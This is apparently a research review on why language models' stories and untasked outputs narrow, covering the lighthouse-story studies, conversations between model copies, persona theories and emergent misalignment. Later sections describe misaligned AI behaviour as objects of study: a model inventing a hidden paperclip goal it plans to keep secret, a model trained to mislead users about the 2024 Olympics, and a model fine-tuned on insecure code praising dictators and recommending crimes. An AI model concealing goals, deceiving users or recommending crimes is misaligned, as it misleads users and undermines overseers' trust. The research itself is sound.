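Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when the model is running cannot solve the problem alone. These results suggest that they can solve a good part of it for someone willing to ask for five stories and choose one. In verbalized sampling, asking for a list may matter more than asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that, on questions with many right answers, verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for many answers, or worse. For stories, however, when people rated the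 difference between pairs on a four-point scale, the average was 2.74 for the ordinary request, 2.76 for a plain list and 3.06 for verbalized sampling. Verbalized sampling's replies received low marks for quality in Chen and colleagues' earlier comparison, so the extra variety may come with lower quality.

### Elias in the lighthouse

A taste for the familiar does not easily explain which stories models write most often. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, gave four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute five simple requests, such as "Write a story", a thousand times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3 per cent contained at least one of eleven words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the location "lighthouse", and professions such as keeper, clockmaker and librarian. About half of the stories had a lighthouse. Elias was typical of Gemini, Mara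 of GPT and Elara of Olmo, but almost all of the models used nearly all of the words.

The name Elias appears about 900 times as often in these stories as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels by human writers.

| Uses per million words | Elias | Elara | Lighthouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories by the four models | 2,428 | 1,221 | 3,005 |
| Published novels | 2.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Fiction in Olmo 3's pretraining data | 4.0 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
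| Fiction in Olmo 3's post-training data | 52.7 | 108 | 10.1 |

If preference training only exaggerated the base model's favourites, these words would be a surprising result. A lighthouse story might still consist of very predictable sentences, so the two explanations are compatible.

Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, and 3,053 of them (just under 4 per cent) contained one of the eleven words. The rate was 3.0 per cent in the SFT data, 8.0 per cent in the DPO data and 10.9 per cent in the RL data. They conclude that a small number of stories in the later stages had an outsized influence.

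This evidence doesn't trace the pattern all the way to its source, although Mozo Quesada and colleagues say it does, because nobody retrained Olmo without the lighthouse stories to see whether Elias would disappear. By raw count, most of the stories with these words were in the SFT data. Hamilton and Mimno also counted only the preferred answer in each DPO pair, whereas DPO trains the model on the difference between the two answers. If lighthouses are equally common in the rejected answers, the pairs would do little to make the model favour them. The other three companies don't publish their data, so applying the explanation to their models is a guess, though a plausible one given how similar the stories are.

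### Whether refusal training is to blame

Very few of these stories come from safety training. Hamilton and Mimno list one source of safety examples, WildGuardMix, which supplied 101 of the 78,958 stories. The eleven words appear in 22.8 per cent of its stories, the highest rate of any source, but that is only about 23 stories. A set of examples that teaches models to obey several constraints at once has nearly the same rate and contributes more than 300 such stories.

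Most of the stories, about 59,000, derive from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Many are fan fiction about Japanese series, video games and American cartoons, and some contain toilet humour or adult material. Olmo 3 rarely writes such stories. Hamilton and Mimno therefore speculate that post-training steers models away from adult content and copyrighted characters, leaving them with the most innocuous stories in the data. A story about a lonely lighthouse keeper called Elias, for example, has no offensive content or copyrighted characters. Hamilton and Mimno left this idea for future work.

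Safety training could thus contribute to narrowing without supplying any lighthouse stories, and it could also have helped reduce the conflict in Li and colleagues' continuations. But narrowing happens without safety training too. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They fine-tuned models on sets of roughly 200,000 short synthetic stories, chosen to cover 5, 14 or 48 topics. With ordinary SFT, models trained on fewer topics also wrote about fewer topics. The training sets differed only in their range of topics, which had nothing to do with refusing requests.

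A user who removes a model's refusals has little reason to expect more varied plots, because the edit would leave in the weights the effects of training on narrow examples and conventional judges' preferences. It might bring back some conflict in the stories, which would be worth testing separately.

### Fine-tuning on books

Further training can change an assistant's prose a great deal. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) compared 28 trained writers, nearly all from leading graduate creative writing programmes, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The task was to write a passage of 200 to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, from a description of its content. Writers and models saw the same twenty sample excerpts and the same notes on the author's style.

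Chakrabarty and Dhillon then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They divided the books into excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained the model to write the excerpt from the description. They kept the test passages out of the training set. The same writers and 131 other readers served as judges, though no writer judged their own work. They chose between human and machine passages without knowing which was which.

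| Share of comparisons won by the model | With samples in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, expert judges | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Quality, other readers | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Closeness to the author's style, expert judges | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Closeness to the author's style, other readers | 47.3% | 80.0% |

The experts' judgments changed sharply, and they agreed with one another far more than the other readers did. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate phrasing that experts use to recognize machine prose. The two columns are not perfectly comparable because the first covers three models and 50 authors, while the second covers only GPT-4o and 30 authors.

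This shows that an assistant's habits of style can be changed after training. GPT-4o had already been through all of its post-training, and no part of the fine-tuning was aimed at its refusals. But the experiment measured quality and style, not variety. The instructions fixed the content of every passage, so the model did not choose the plot. A model trained on one novelist may well be less varied than before, though its style is more interesting. Thirty such models would differ from one another, which helps a writer who wants a particular voice more than one who wants a surprising story.

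### Keeping the base model's choice of subject

Springer and colleagues tried to preserve variety during post-training. They treat writing as two decisions: what to write about, $z$, and how to write it. For a request $x$, an ordinary assistant's replies follow

$$P^{*}(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} R^{*}(z \mid x)\, Q^{*}(y \mid x, z)$$

where $R^{*}$ is the range of subjects it learned in post-training and $Q^{*}$ is its way of writing about each one. Springer and colleagues want to keep the assistant's $Q^{*}$ but replace $R^{*}$ with $R$, the wider range from pretraining.

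One method adds short tags to the pretraining text that name the topic, location, characters and other features of the passage that follows, so the model learns to write tags as well as prose. Post-training examples carry tags too, but the training doesn't count the model's errors on them. At this stage, the model therefore learns how to write about a subject without learning which subjects to choose. When someone asks for a story, the model first writes its own tags, perhaps a location of Baghdad and a character called Mir Hussein, and then a story to match.

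At 2.5 billion weights, the base model scored 8.56 on the entropy of story features such as location, genre and the main character's name, compared with 6.88 for an ordinary SFT model and 8.30 for the model trained with tags. Training with tags therefore closed about 85 per cent of the gap between the ordinary SFT model and the base model. The tagged model did about as well as the ordinary one on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and a language model rated its stories at least as good as the ordinary model's at the same level of variety.

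A user at home can't apply this method to an existing model. When Springer and colleagues added tags only in post-training, a model with 1 billion weights scored 7.06, compared with 6.64 for ordinary SFT and 7.67 for the full method. The models are also tiny by current standards, and their sample stories are barely coherent.

Post-training may narrow stories more in larger models. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, Springer and colleagues found that larger base models produced more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger assistants generally produced less varied ones. They attribute the assistants' loss of variety to larger models fitting the post-training examples more closely.

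### Letting two models write together

If a base model offers variety and an assistant offers control, a program could switch between them as it writes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, do this one word at a time. In their best version, the assistant supplies punctuation and formatting. Otherwise the program looks at the base model's most likely next token and lets the base model write if

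$$\max_{y_t} P_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) < \gamma$$

In this formula, the user sets the threshold $\gamma$. If the most likely word after "Afterwards I washed the" has a probability of 0.6 and the threshold is 0.7, the base model chooses the next word. If one word were almost certain, the assistant would write it. With a higher threshold, the base model writes more of the text. It tends to contribute most near the beginning, where a story introduces its characters and could still develop in many ways.

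Wang and colleagues compared the mixture with an assistant at settings where an automatic scorer rated their quality about equally. On one set of open-ended requests, four human judges preferred the mixture for diversity 79.0 per cent of the time and for creativity 79.6 per cent of the time. On a second set, made up of real chat requests, the figures were 63.9 and 61.8 per cent. The judges also rated the mixture higher for quality on both sets. Long stories were tested only automatically, and the mixture's varied more in turning points and emotional intensity at comparable quality. Mixing two assistants by the same rule had almost no effect, so the gain comes from the base model, not the switching.

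Wang and colleagues' mixture needs both models in memory at once, and it sometimes ends a text too early when the user pushes it towards variety. In *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) tried to get the same benefit from one model. They used the mixture to answer 4,000 writing requests three times each, put markers around the stretches that came from the base model, and fine-tuned the assistant on the result. The assistant learned to insert the markers itself and to write more like a base model between them.

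In tests on stories, this raised the Vendi Score of all five assistants tested. For a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, the score rose from 2.9 to 4.7, compared with 4.0 after training on the same text without the markers and 3.5 with the original two-model mixture. Across four models, the mixture raised the Vendi Score in three and the mean distance in two, a less consistent benefit than Wang and colleagues reported.

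The quality scores are mixed, although Sahu and colleagues say that quality did not suffer. Scores from a model trained on writers' preferences rose from 5.93 to 6.65 out of 10 for the Llama model's stories but fell from 7.39 to 6.32 for those of the largest Qwen3 model. Relevance to the prompt fell in all five models. This is the usual tradeoff of less control for more variety, but it is a better one than a base model offers.

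Human judges compared sets of five short stories written by the Llama model before and after the training. They judged the retrained model's stories more creative in 70.3 per cent of comparisons and more diverse in 57.4 per cent, but only the creativity result was statistically significant. Sahu and colleagues left out the quality ratings because the judges agreed on them less than chance would predict. When asked for a story about the only person who remembers yesterday, the original model opened three stories in a row with "I woke up to an eerie silence". The retrained model's openings included a walk down the street, a whispering crowd and a narrator complaining that everyone has forgotten.

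## What models write when given no task

Even a vague request for a story determines much of what a model writes. Some researchers and hobbyists therefore remove the request as well, to see which subjects a model writes about without one. The model still needs some text to continue, and the results depend heavily on that text.

### Thirty-six neutral openings

Kwon and Zou, who compared metaphors about time with and without chat templates, also ran a much larger study in which they gave models no task. They used 16 models, none of them base models, from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families, with between 3 and 671 billion weights.

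The researchers wrote 36 openings that name no subject, six in each of six styles. Examples are "Actually,", "Let's think step by step.", "I want to talk about something.", "Shall we explore something?", "This article presents" and a lone question mark. For each sample, a program picked an opening at random and gave the model only that text, without a system prompt or chat template. Each model wrote 16,000 continuations of up to 4,096 tokens at temperature 1, for a total of 256,000 across all models.

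Without a template, models sometimes repeat themselves until they run out of tokens. Kwon and Zou counted text as repetitive if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred at least five times in a row and the repeats made up at least 5 per cent of the output. They kept only the text before the repetition began.

GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models under test, then labelled each text with a broad subject, such as mathematics, and a narrower one, such as topology. Kwon and Zou dropped the 3.8 per cent of samples that it couldn't label. To check for bias, they had a Claude model and a Gemini model relabel about 33,000 samples. Any two of the three labellers agreed on the broad subject for 72 to 75 per cent of these samples, and the main differences between families were the same whichever model did the labelling.

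| Family | Programming and mathematics | Religion | Programming text at advanced or expert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 51.7% | under 0.05% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek | 19.9% | 4.6% | 56.4% |
| Qwen | 22.7% | 2.6% | 35.7% |
| Llama | lowest of the four | 1.9% | 27.6% |

GPT-OSS had by far the strongest preference. Programming accounted for 27.1 per cent of its texts and mathematics for 24.6 per cent. Llama's most common subject was literature, at 9.1 per cent, followed by psychology and philosophy. Its literary texts were often fantasy, while GPT-OSS produced hardly any short stories, fantasy, science fiction or romance. Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions with answers.

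Some of these preferences are small. DeepSeek wrote about religion more often than the other families did, but still in fewer than 5 per cent of its texts. The differences are nevertheless systematic. A simple classifier could identify the model family from a single text 80 per cent of the time, and the exact model half the time. The two sizes of GPT-OSS wrote about almost the same mix of subjects.

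### Leftovers of the assistant

Repetitive text appeared in 6.8 per cent of the samples, ranging from 1.9 per cent for DeepSeek to 10.3 per cent for Qwen. GPT-OSS mostly repeated bits of formatting, such as an empty code block. Llama sometimes repeated invitations to follow someone on social media, and in one sample the links led to real personal accounts.

Polite phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to" appeared in more than a quarter of the repetitive samples from both Qwen and GPT-OSS. These phrases are typical of an assistant, and the models produced them even without a template or a user. Removing the template therefore did not turn the models back into base models.

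When Kwon and Zou put the same openings inside the usual chat template, the models often gave a short reply asking what the user wanted. For example, the reply to "Let's think step by step" was "What would you like to think through step by step?" These replies don't show that GPT-OSS favours programming problems or that Llama favours fantasy. But the outputs with and without the template come from the same weights, so there is no obvious reason to call those without it more genuine.

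The subjects models write about probably reflect their training data. Kwon and Zou suspect, for instance, that Qwen's developers trained it on a lot of exam questions. The study included no base models, so it cannot show whether a preference came from pretraining or post-training.

A model's preference for a subject is also different from its skill at it. GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2 per cent of its samples, but Kwon and Zou note that it isn't necessarily worse than the other families on legal tests. Similarly, a model that rarely writes stories unprompted may still write a good one when asked.

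### How neutral the openings were

Kwon and Zou tested whether the results depended on particular openings by splitting the 36 openings into two halves, with the same number from each style. They compared the subjects from each half using a measure that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. The average over ten random splits was 0.06, so the exact wording within a style made little difference.

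The style of the opening mattered more, and it can make some subjects much more likely without naming any. Mathematics and programming ranked near the top after conversational openings, reasoning phrases and punctuation, while openings such as "This study analyzes" led to more medicine and biology. This makes sense because "Let's think step by step" often accompanies mathematics problems and "This study analyzes" sounds like the summary of a scientific paper.

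The percentages are averages over one mix of openings. Suppose a model writes mathematics 40 per cent of the time after reasoning phrases and 10 per cent of the time after each of the other five styles. If all six styles are equally common, mathematics makes up 15 per cent of its output. If half of the openings are reasoning phrases, the figure is 25 per cent, even though the model is the same. The gap between GPT-OSS and the other families is more informative than any single percentage, since all of them received the same mix.

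### Hermes 3 and the blank system prompt

Developers have reported that their own models behave oddly when given almost no input. Nous Research made Hermes 3 by removing refusals from its training examples and fine-tuning Llama 3.1 models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the rest. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) describes the models as highly sensitive to the system prompt, and reports that the largest doesn't necessarily take on the persona of a helpful assistant when that prompt is empty.

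In Nous Research's *Freedom at the Frontier*, the post that announced the model, the input was a blank system prompt and the user message "Who are you?" The model replied as a frightened character who looked around in confusion and could not remember anything. When the user asked what it could see and whether it really remembered nothing, it described a room with walls, a ceiling and some furniture. Nous Research called this "Amnesia Mode" and invited people to explore "the labyrinth lurking within the weights".

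The model's training may offer a simpler explanation. Training strongly encouraged the model to follow the system prompt, and about 6 per cent of the training text was role-play. If the model learned to take its character from the system prompt, a scene about somebody with no identity is a fairly natural response to a question about identity when the prompt supplies none. The user's second message then encouraged the model to continue the scene. Nobody has tested this explanation, for example by retraining the model without the role-play.

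Nous Research first reported that the amnesia appeared only in the 405-billion-parameter model. VentureBeat's *Meet Hermes 3, the powerful new open source AI model* quoted its conclusion that the behaviour emerged somewhere above 70 billion parameters. Users then reproduced it in the smaller models, though less often, and the company corrected its post. A behaviour that is rarer in small models is easy to miss in a few tries. The post still doesn't show how often the amnesia occurs at any size, or whether it occurs with a different opening question.

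### Two copies of Claude

Anthropic gave a more thorough report in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), which describes how the company tested the models before release. Anthropic connected two copies of Opus 4 and let them talk. The card quotes only parts of the instructions, such as "You have complete freedom" and "Feel free to pursue whatever you want". In the sample transcripts, each copy greets the other as an AI.

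In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or silence in the form of blank space. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic named the end point the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and says it did not train the model to behave this way. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who set up the experiments recalls a "surreal night" of reading the transcripts.

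Such a conversation is close to having no task only at the start. After that, each copy mostly receives text that the other has written, so a slight leaning can build up. For illustration, if each message were 10 per cent more effusive than the one before, the conversation would be about twice as effusive after 7 messages and 17 times as effusive after 30. This kind of build-up fits another of Anthropic's results. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually after discussing consciousness and thanking each other but before reaching the spiritual stage. The rule that kept the copies talking in the other conversations was therefore part of the reason they reached that stage.

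The pattern also appeared, though much less often, in automated safety tests where Anthropic gave the model specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. About 13 per cent of these conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. One began with plans for a criminal network, including encrypted dead drops, and ended with "The gateless gate stands open."

### Later conversations between copies

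Anthropic repeated the experiment on a range of models for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (2026). It ran 200 conversations per model and varied the wording of an instruction to act freely in an open-ended context. Consciousness was the main subject in 72 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5 per cent of those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The blissful ending occurred in 32 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. Opus 4.6's conversations usually ended with exchanges of single emoji, and Mythos Preview's with circular discussion of why the conversation wouldn't end.

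The change of subject may be smaller than it looks. Mythos Preview's most common topic, at 50 per cent, was uncertainty about its own experience, and one of its typical openings is to ask the other copy what its experience is like right now. A researcher using broader categories could have classed much of that as consciousness. The change in endings is clearer, and shows that the blissful state belongs to particular models rather than to Claude models in general. Anthropic says these differences reveal distinct "personalities", but doubts whether they amount to more than trained habits of style.

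Mythos Preview discusses its own uncertainty when talking with a copy of itself, but the same card describes different behavior when a user repeatedly sent only "hi". The model was confused for about seven turns and then often began a serial story. In one, a comic fantasy, eleven animals from "Hi-topia" set out to confront a villain called Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter.

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), working outside Anthropic, ran five 60-message conversations between copies of each of seven models for *Worldviews in Large Language Models*. They published the full instruction, which tells each copy that it is talking to another AI agent and has "complete freedom to explore any topic, idea, or direction". Every conversation began with "Hello!" Four of the models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) settled into spiritual or symbolic exchanges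 within the first half. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

Anthropic no longer found the blissful ending in the generation of models that includes Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two studies used different instructions and definitions. Anthropic looked for long runs of capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, while Lopez-Sola and colleagues also counted quieter meditative writing. Either difference could explain why their findings conflict.

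Lopez-Sola and colleagues also tried other openings, such as calling the copies philosophers or starting with an arithmetic problem, but only on some of the models. DeepSeek had three arithmetic conversations, for example, and Qwen had one as a philosopher. These samples are too small to measure how much the opening matters.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, varied the opening far more. They had two copies of each model debate 20 controversial subjects, one in favour and one against. They then subtracted what all the texts on a subject had in common and mapped the embeddings. The debates began in a shared region, and each model's then moved to an area of its own, even when both copies had neutral roles. The separation score, which divides the average squared distance to the nearest other model's endings by the average squared spread of a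 model's own endings, is less convincing. Scores ran from 1.5 to 4.1, but two groups with the same centre and spread would score 2. Even so, a recognisable manner seems to have survived the change of subject. Claude Haiku, for instance, tended to comment on the discussion itself.

### A single agent with nothing to do

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested models without a second copy to talk to. Szeider ran six models three times each as agents that could store notes, message a human operator and pass themselves a note at the end of each of ten cycles. The system prompt contained the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want".

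GPT-5 and o3 invented projects in each of their three runs. In one run, o3 designed an algorithm based on ants that leave warning scents. Claude Opus 4.1 philosophized about its own nature every time, while Grok 4 did something different in each run.

Szeider used a single prompt wording, which also described each agent as autonomous, existing in cycles and built for "continuous exploration". That description gives a model plenty of reasons to write about itself. All six models ran at temperatures between 0 and 0.2, so three matching runs are weaker evidence than they would be at temperature 1.

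### Separating a tendency from its opening

A stable tendency should persist across many different openings, whereas an effect of the opening should change when the opening does. To tell them apart, researchers need to try several kinds of opening, draw many samples from each and count every outcome.

The openings should differ in more than wording, and some should avoid loaded terms. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) asked each model in three ways, 100 times each, what it would like to talk about, partly because a word such as "freedom" could skew the answers. It would be useful to know how often two copies of Claude discuss consciousness when nobody has mentioned freedom or told them they are both AIs.

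Counting is straightforward once the categories are fixed. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) collected 50 completions of each of eight vague prompts from a base model and an assistant model, then recorded how many chose the most common topic. If a topic's true share is $p$ after every opening, and each opening has $n$ samples, chance alone should make the observed shares vary with a standard deviation of

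$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Kwon and Zou had about 444 samples per opening for each model. A topic with a true share of 25 per cent should therefore vary by chance by about 2 percentage points between openings. If it makes up 5 per cent of the texts after one opening and 60 per cent after another, the opening accounts for much of the result.

The report needs to include all the samples, even the dull, repetitive and failed ones. A reply that occurs only 5 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of turning up at least once in 20 tries, and readers who see only that reply can't tell how rare it is.

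## Whether unfiltered output reveals an underlying character

Researchers can show that a tendency persists across many openings without knowing why the model has it. People who say that a base or uncensored model shows what a chatbot is "really like" usually explain its tendencies by assuming that something with its own character lies under the assistant. Some researchers disagree, and the answer affects what to expect after removing a layer.

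### Three views of what lies underneath

One view is that post-training puts a mask on something alien. Its symbol is the shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, shown wearing a friendly face. Scott Alexander offered a mild version in *Janus' Simulators* (2023), where he wrote that ChatGPT was no more advanced than its predecessors but "more effectively covers up the alien nature of their shared architecture". *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes, without endorsing it, a stronger version in which the model has its own goals, plays the assistant only because this serves them, and could one day stop. Only the stronger version implies that unfiltered text might expose hidden intentions.

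Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, favour a second view, in which a base model contains many characters and none of them is the real one. To predict what people will write next, a model has to represent what those people know, want and believe. Pretraining therefore teaches it to write as a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training selects one of these, the Assistant, and refines it.

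The third view is that the model has no underlying character, only a distribution of text. Its best-known source is a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, who called language models simulators. As Alexander explains in *Janus' Simulators*, earlier theorists had expected AI to be an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that follows orders or an oracle that answers questions. Janus argued that GPT was none of these because it continues text, and characters come and go as the text requires. Alexander describes a user who got a poor answer, asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question, and got a good one. The first reply was a plausible continuation of a document, not a deliberate attempt to withhold a better answer.

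The second and third views overlap considerably, and Marks and colleagues list Janus among their predecessors. The main difference is how much of the model's behavior a persona is thought to explain. If the Assistant is a coherent character, knowing its traits should help predict what the model will write in new situations. If there is only a distribution, it may be more useful to ask which training examples the new situation resembles.

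Some results already reported fit poorly with a simple mask theory. If removing refusals exposed an alien nature common to all language models, different models should change in similar ways. Fafuła's edited models both became more optimistic, but their stated confidence moved in opposite directions.

### How output can change when no persona does

A change in output is weak evidence of a hidden character. To see why, suppose a model has learned three story-writing personas from pretraining, each with its own rate of cruel endings. The model uses one persona for each story, and the probability that it uses a given persona is called that persona's weight.

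| Persona | Cruel endings | Weight in the base model | Weight after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 10% | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Forum poster | 30% | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Villain | 90% | 0.20 | 0.02 |

If persona $k$ has weight $w_k$ and writes cruel endings at rate $c_k$, the overall rate is

$$P(\text{cruel}) = \sum_k w_k c_k$$

The base model's rate is 0.03 + 0.15 + 0.18, or 36 per cent. Post-training lowers it to 0.09 + 0.024 + 0.018, or 13.2 per cent. The stories are much gentler overall, although every persona writes exactly as before.

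The 36 per cent and the 13.2 per cent come from different sets of weights, so the gap between them does not show that the assistant had been hiding its cruelty. The base model's weights come from whatever text its developer collected, which is probably also why Olmo's base model put too much conflict into its fiction. The assistant's cruel endings do not usually come from the villain either. In this example, the adviser writes about 68 per cent of them and the villain about 14 per cent.

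Marks and colleagues discuss a strict form of this idea, in which fine-tuning works like updating on evidence. Each persona's new weight is proportional to its old weight multiplied by how likely that persona was to write the training examples:

$$w'_k \propto w_k \, L_k$$

The weights in the table require examples that are about 19 times as likely to come from the adviser as from the forum poster, and 30 times as likely to come from the adviser as from the villain. Marks and colleagues think the strict form goes too far, because post-training also teaches models some new things.

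The output alone can't show whether the weights or the personas have changed. Suppose post-training left the weights at 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20 but reduced the three rates of cruel endings to 3.7, 11 and 33 per cent. The overall rate would again be 13.2 per cent. A user could tell the difference with a prompt that brings out the villain, which would restore the 90 per cent rate in the first case but give only 33 per cent in the second. The feeble villains that Yi and colleagues got from assistant models look more like the second case, although their prompts may not have brought out the villain fully.

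### Evidence for persona selection

Marks and colleagues draw their evidence from three areas, one of which is behaviour that makes sense for a character but not for software. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

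In a more telling example, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants and wrote the opening of its reasoning themselves, with words about being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips" and a plan to keep this secret. Paperclips are the stock example of a misaligned goal in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded that goal, and think the model made up a secret to fit the kind of AI that the researchers' opening implied. A reader who saw only the output might well take it as a confession and as proof of the shoggoth.

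They also cite an experiment on how models generalize, in which researchers trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although its training data included no examples of Pangolin doing so. The model had apparently learned a fact about a character and then written accordingly.

The third kind of evidence comes from inside the network. Researchers can break a model's activations into features, patterns that respond to recognizable things such as sarcasm or secrecy. When researchers strengthen features that respond to sarcastic people in pretraining text, the assistant becomes sarcastic too. The assistant thus seems to share features with the other characters the model can portray. Marks and colleagues warn that inherited features may simply be easier to interpret than ones learned in post-training,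 which would bias the evidence toward them.

Much of this evidence fits the third view equally well. People writing about sugar cravings use the phrase "our ancestors", so a model could produce it without representing a character. The theory is also hard to refute with odd behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5 has labelled 3 + 5 = 8 incorrect and then, in the next line, correct. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the model portraying the character poorly, as an actor might when given contradictory directions. That may be right, but if human-like output supports the theory and other output is explained as bad acting, few transcripts could count against it.

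### Whether anything acts besides the persona

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all of a model's goal-directed behaviour. The possibilities they describe range from the shoggoth to what they call the operating system view, in which the network runs characters, including the Assistant, as a computer runs programs and has no aims of its own to pursue through them.

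The router view falls between these. It holds that post-training teaches the network a simple way of choosing among personas. For example, a model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn to switch personas whenever a user seems bored. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its personas wanted to. Marks and colleagues give a similar example about honesty, in which a developer trains a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model learns to switch, for that subject only, to a persona whose knowledge stops in 2020, so the user gets a false impression without any persona lying.

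Claude Opus 4.6's behavior without chat formatting is evidence against a strong shoggoth, meaning an underlying agent with its own goals behind the assistant character. When the model receives "Please write me a poem about cats" without that formatting, it continues as if the words were part of a programming file. Outside a conversation, it usually continues documents much as a base model would and shows no sign of having its own goals.

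A coin-toss test is harder to explain. The researchers wrote a user's message that promised one of two tasks depending on a coin toss, and cut it off just before the result. One task was a simple probability problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to choose when given the option. The other was a request for help poisoning a city's water, which it tends to avoid. The model completed the message with "heads", which led to the probability problem, 88 per cent of the time and with "tails" 1 per cent of the time. The preference held across 50 versions that varied the tasks and swapped which side of the coin led to which task. The base model usually gave the two results about equal probability.

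The preference appeared in text from the user's turn, where the Assistant wasn't supposed to be speaking. The network may have acquired preferences of its own that match the Assistant's, it may have learned to predict stories that go the Assistant's way, or the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues don't think the test shows which explanation is right. The test still matters for unfiltered output because the base model showed no such preference. Post-training must therefore have created it, and removing post-training would not uncover whatever lies behind it.

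Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether their theory will last. Networks with no pretraining have learned to play Go at a superhuman level through RL, so goal-directed behaviour can arise without a persona to copy. Much longer RL could produce more such behaviour in language models. But Marks and colleagues say that post-training grew substantially in 2025 without making the theory's predictions of what assistants do noticeably less accurate.

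### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for the Assistant's place among a model's other personas. The researchers used assistant models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and 275 roles, such as lawyer, bard, ghost and hive. For each role they combined five system prompts with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies. They discarded replies in which the model hadn't taken on the role and averaged the activations over the rest, which gave each role a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

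Next they looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans to sober professionals such as evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The ordinary assistant was close to the professional extreme. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more directly as

$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar{h}_k$$

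where $\bar{h}_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself and $\bar{h}_k$ is the average for role $k$. They could then steer a model, which means adding some of this vector to its activations, or subtracting it, while it writes.

When Lu and colleagues steered models away from the Assistant persona, the models more readily took on other identities. Qwen, told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, normally answered that a team at Alibaba had developed it. With some steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. With more, the models often became mystical and theatrical. The researchers had pushed the models as far as they could from roles such as consultant and reviewer, and the results varied with the model and the strength of the steering. The mystical persona is therefore not necessarily the models' underlying character.

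To test whether the axis exists before post-training, the researchers took it from the assistant versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the matching base models. The base models continued phrases such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as" 400 times at each steering strength. When steered towards the Assistant, the models produced more speakers who were therapists or consultants and fewer who had a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also more often described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful.

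Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters in the pretraining text and later picks up other associations, such as being an AI. The steering results support this, since a direction created by post-training would not be expected to correspond to "helpful professional" in a base model. They also found nearly the same main directions when they ran the base Gemma on the role-play replies, but that is weaker evidence because the assistant version had written those replies. Such inheritance fits persona selection better than the idea of a friendly mask on something alien, because the base model had already learned to write the friendly character.

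### Emergent misalignment

People often cite two other findings as evidence of an underlying character. One is emergent misalignment, reported by Betley and colleagues in 2025, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example leads to bad conduct in unrelated areas. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley's team fine-tuned an assistant model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. This happened in 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to a broader set of 48. When the training requests presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

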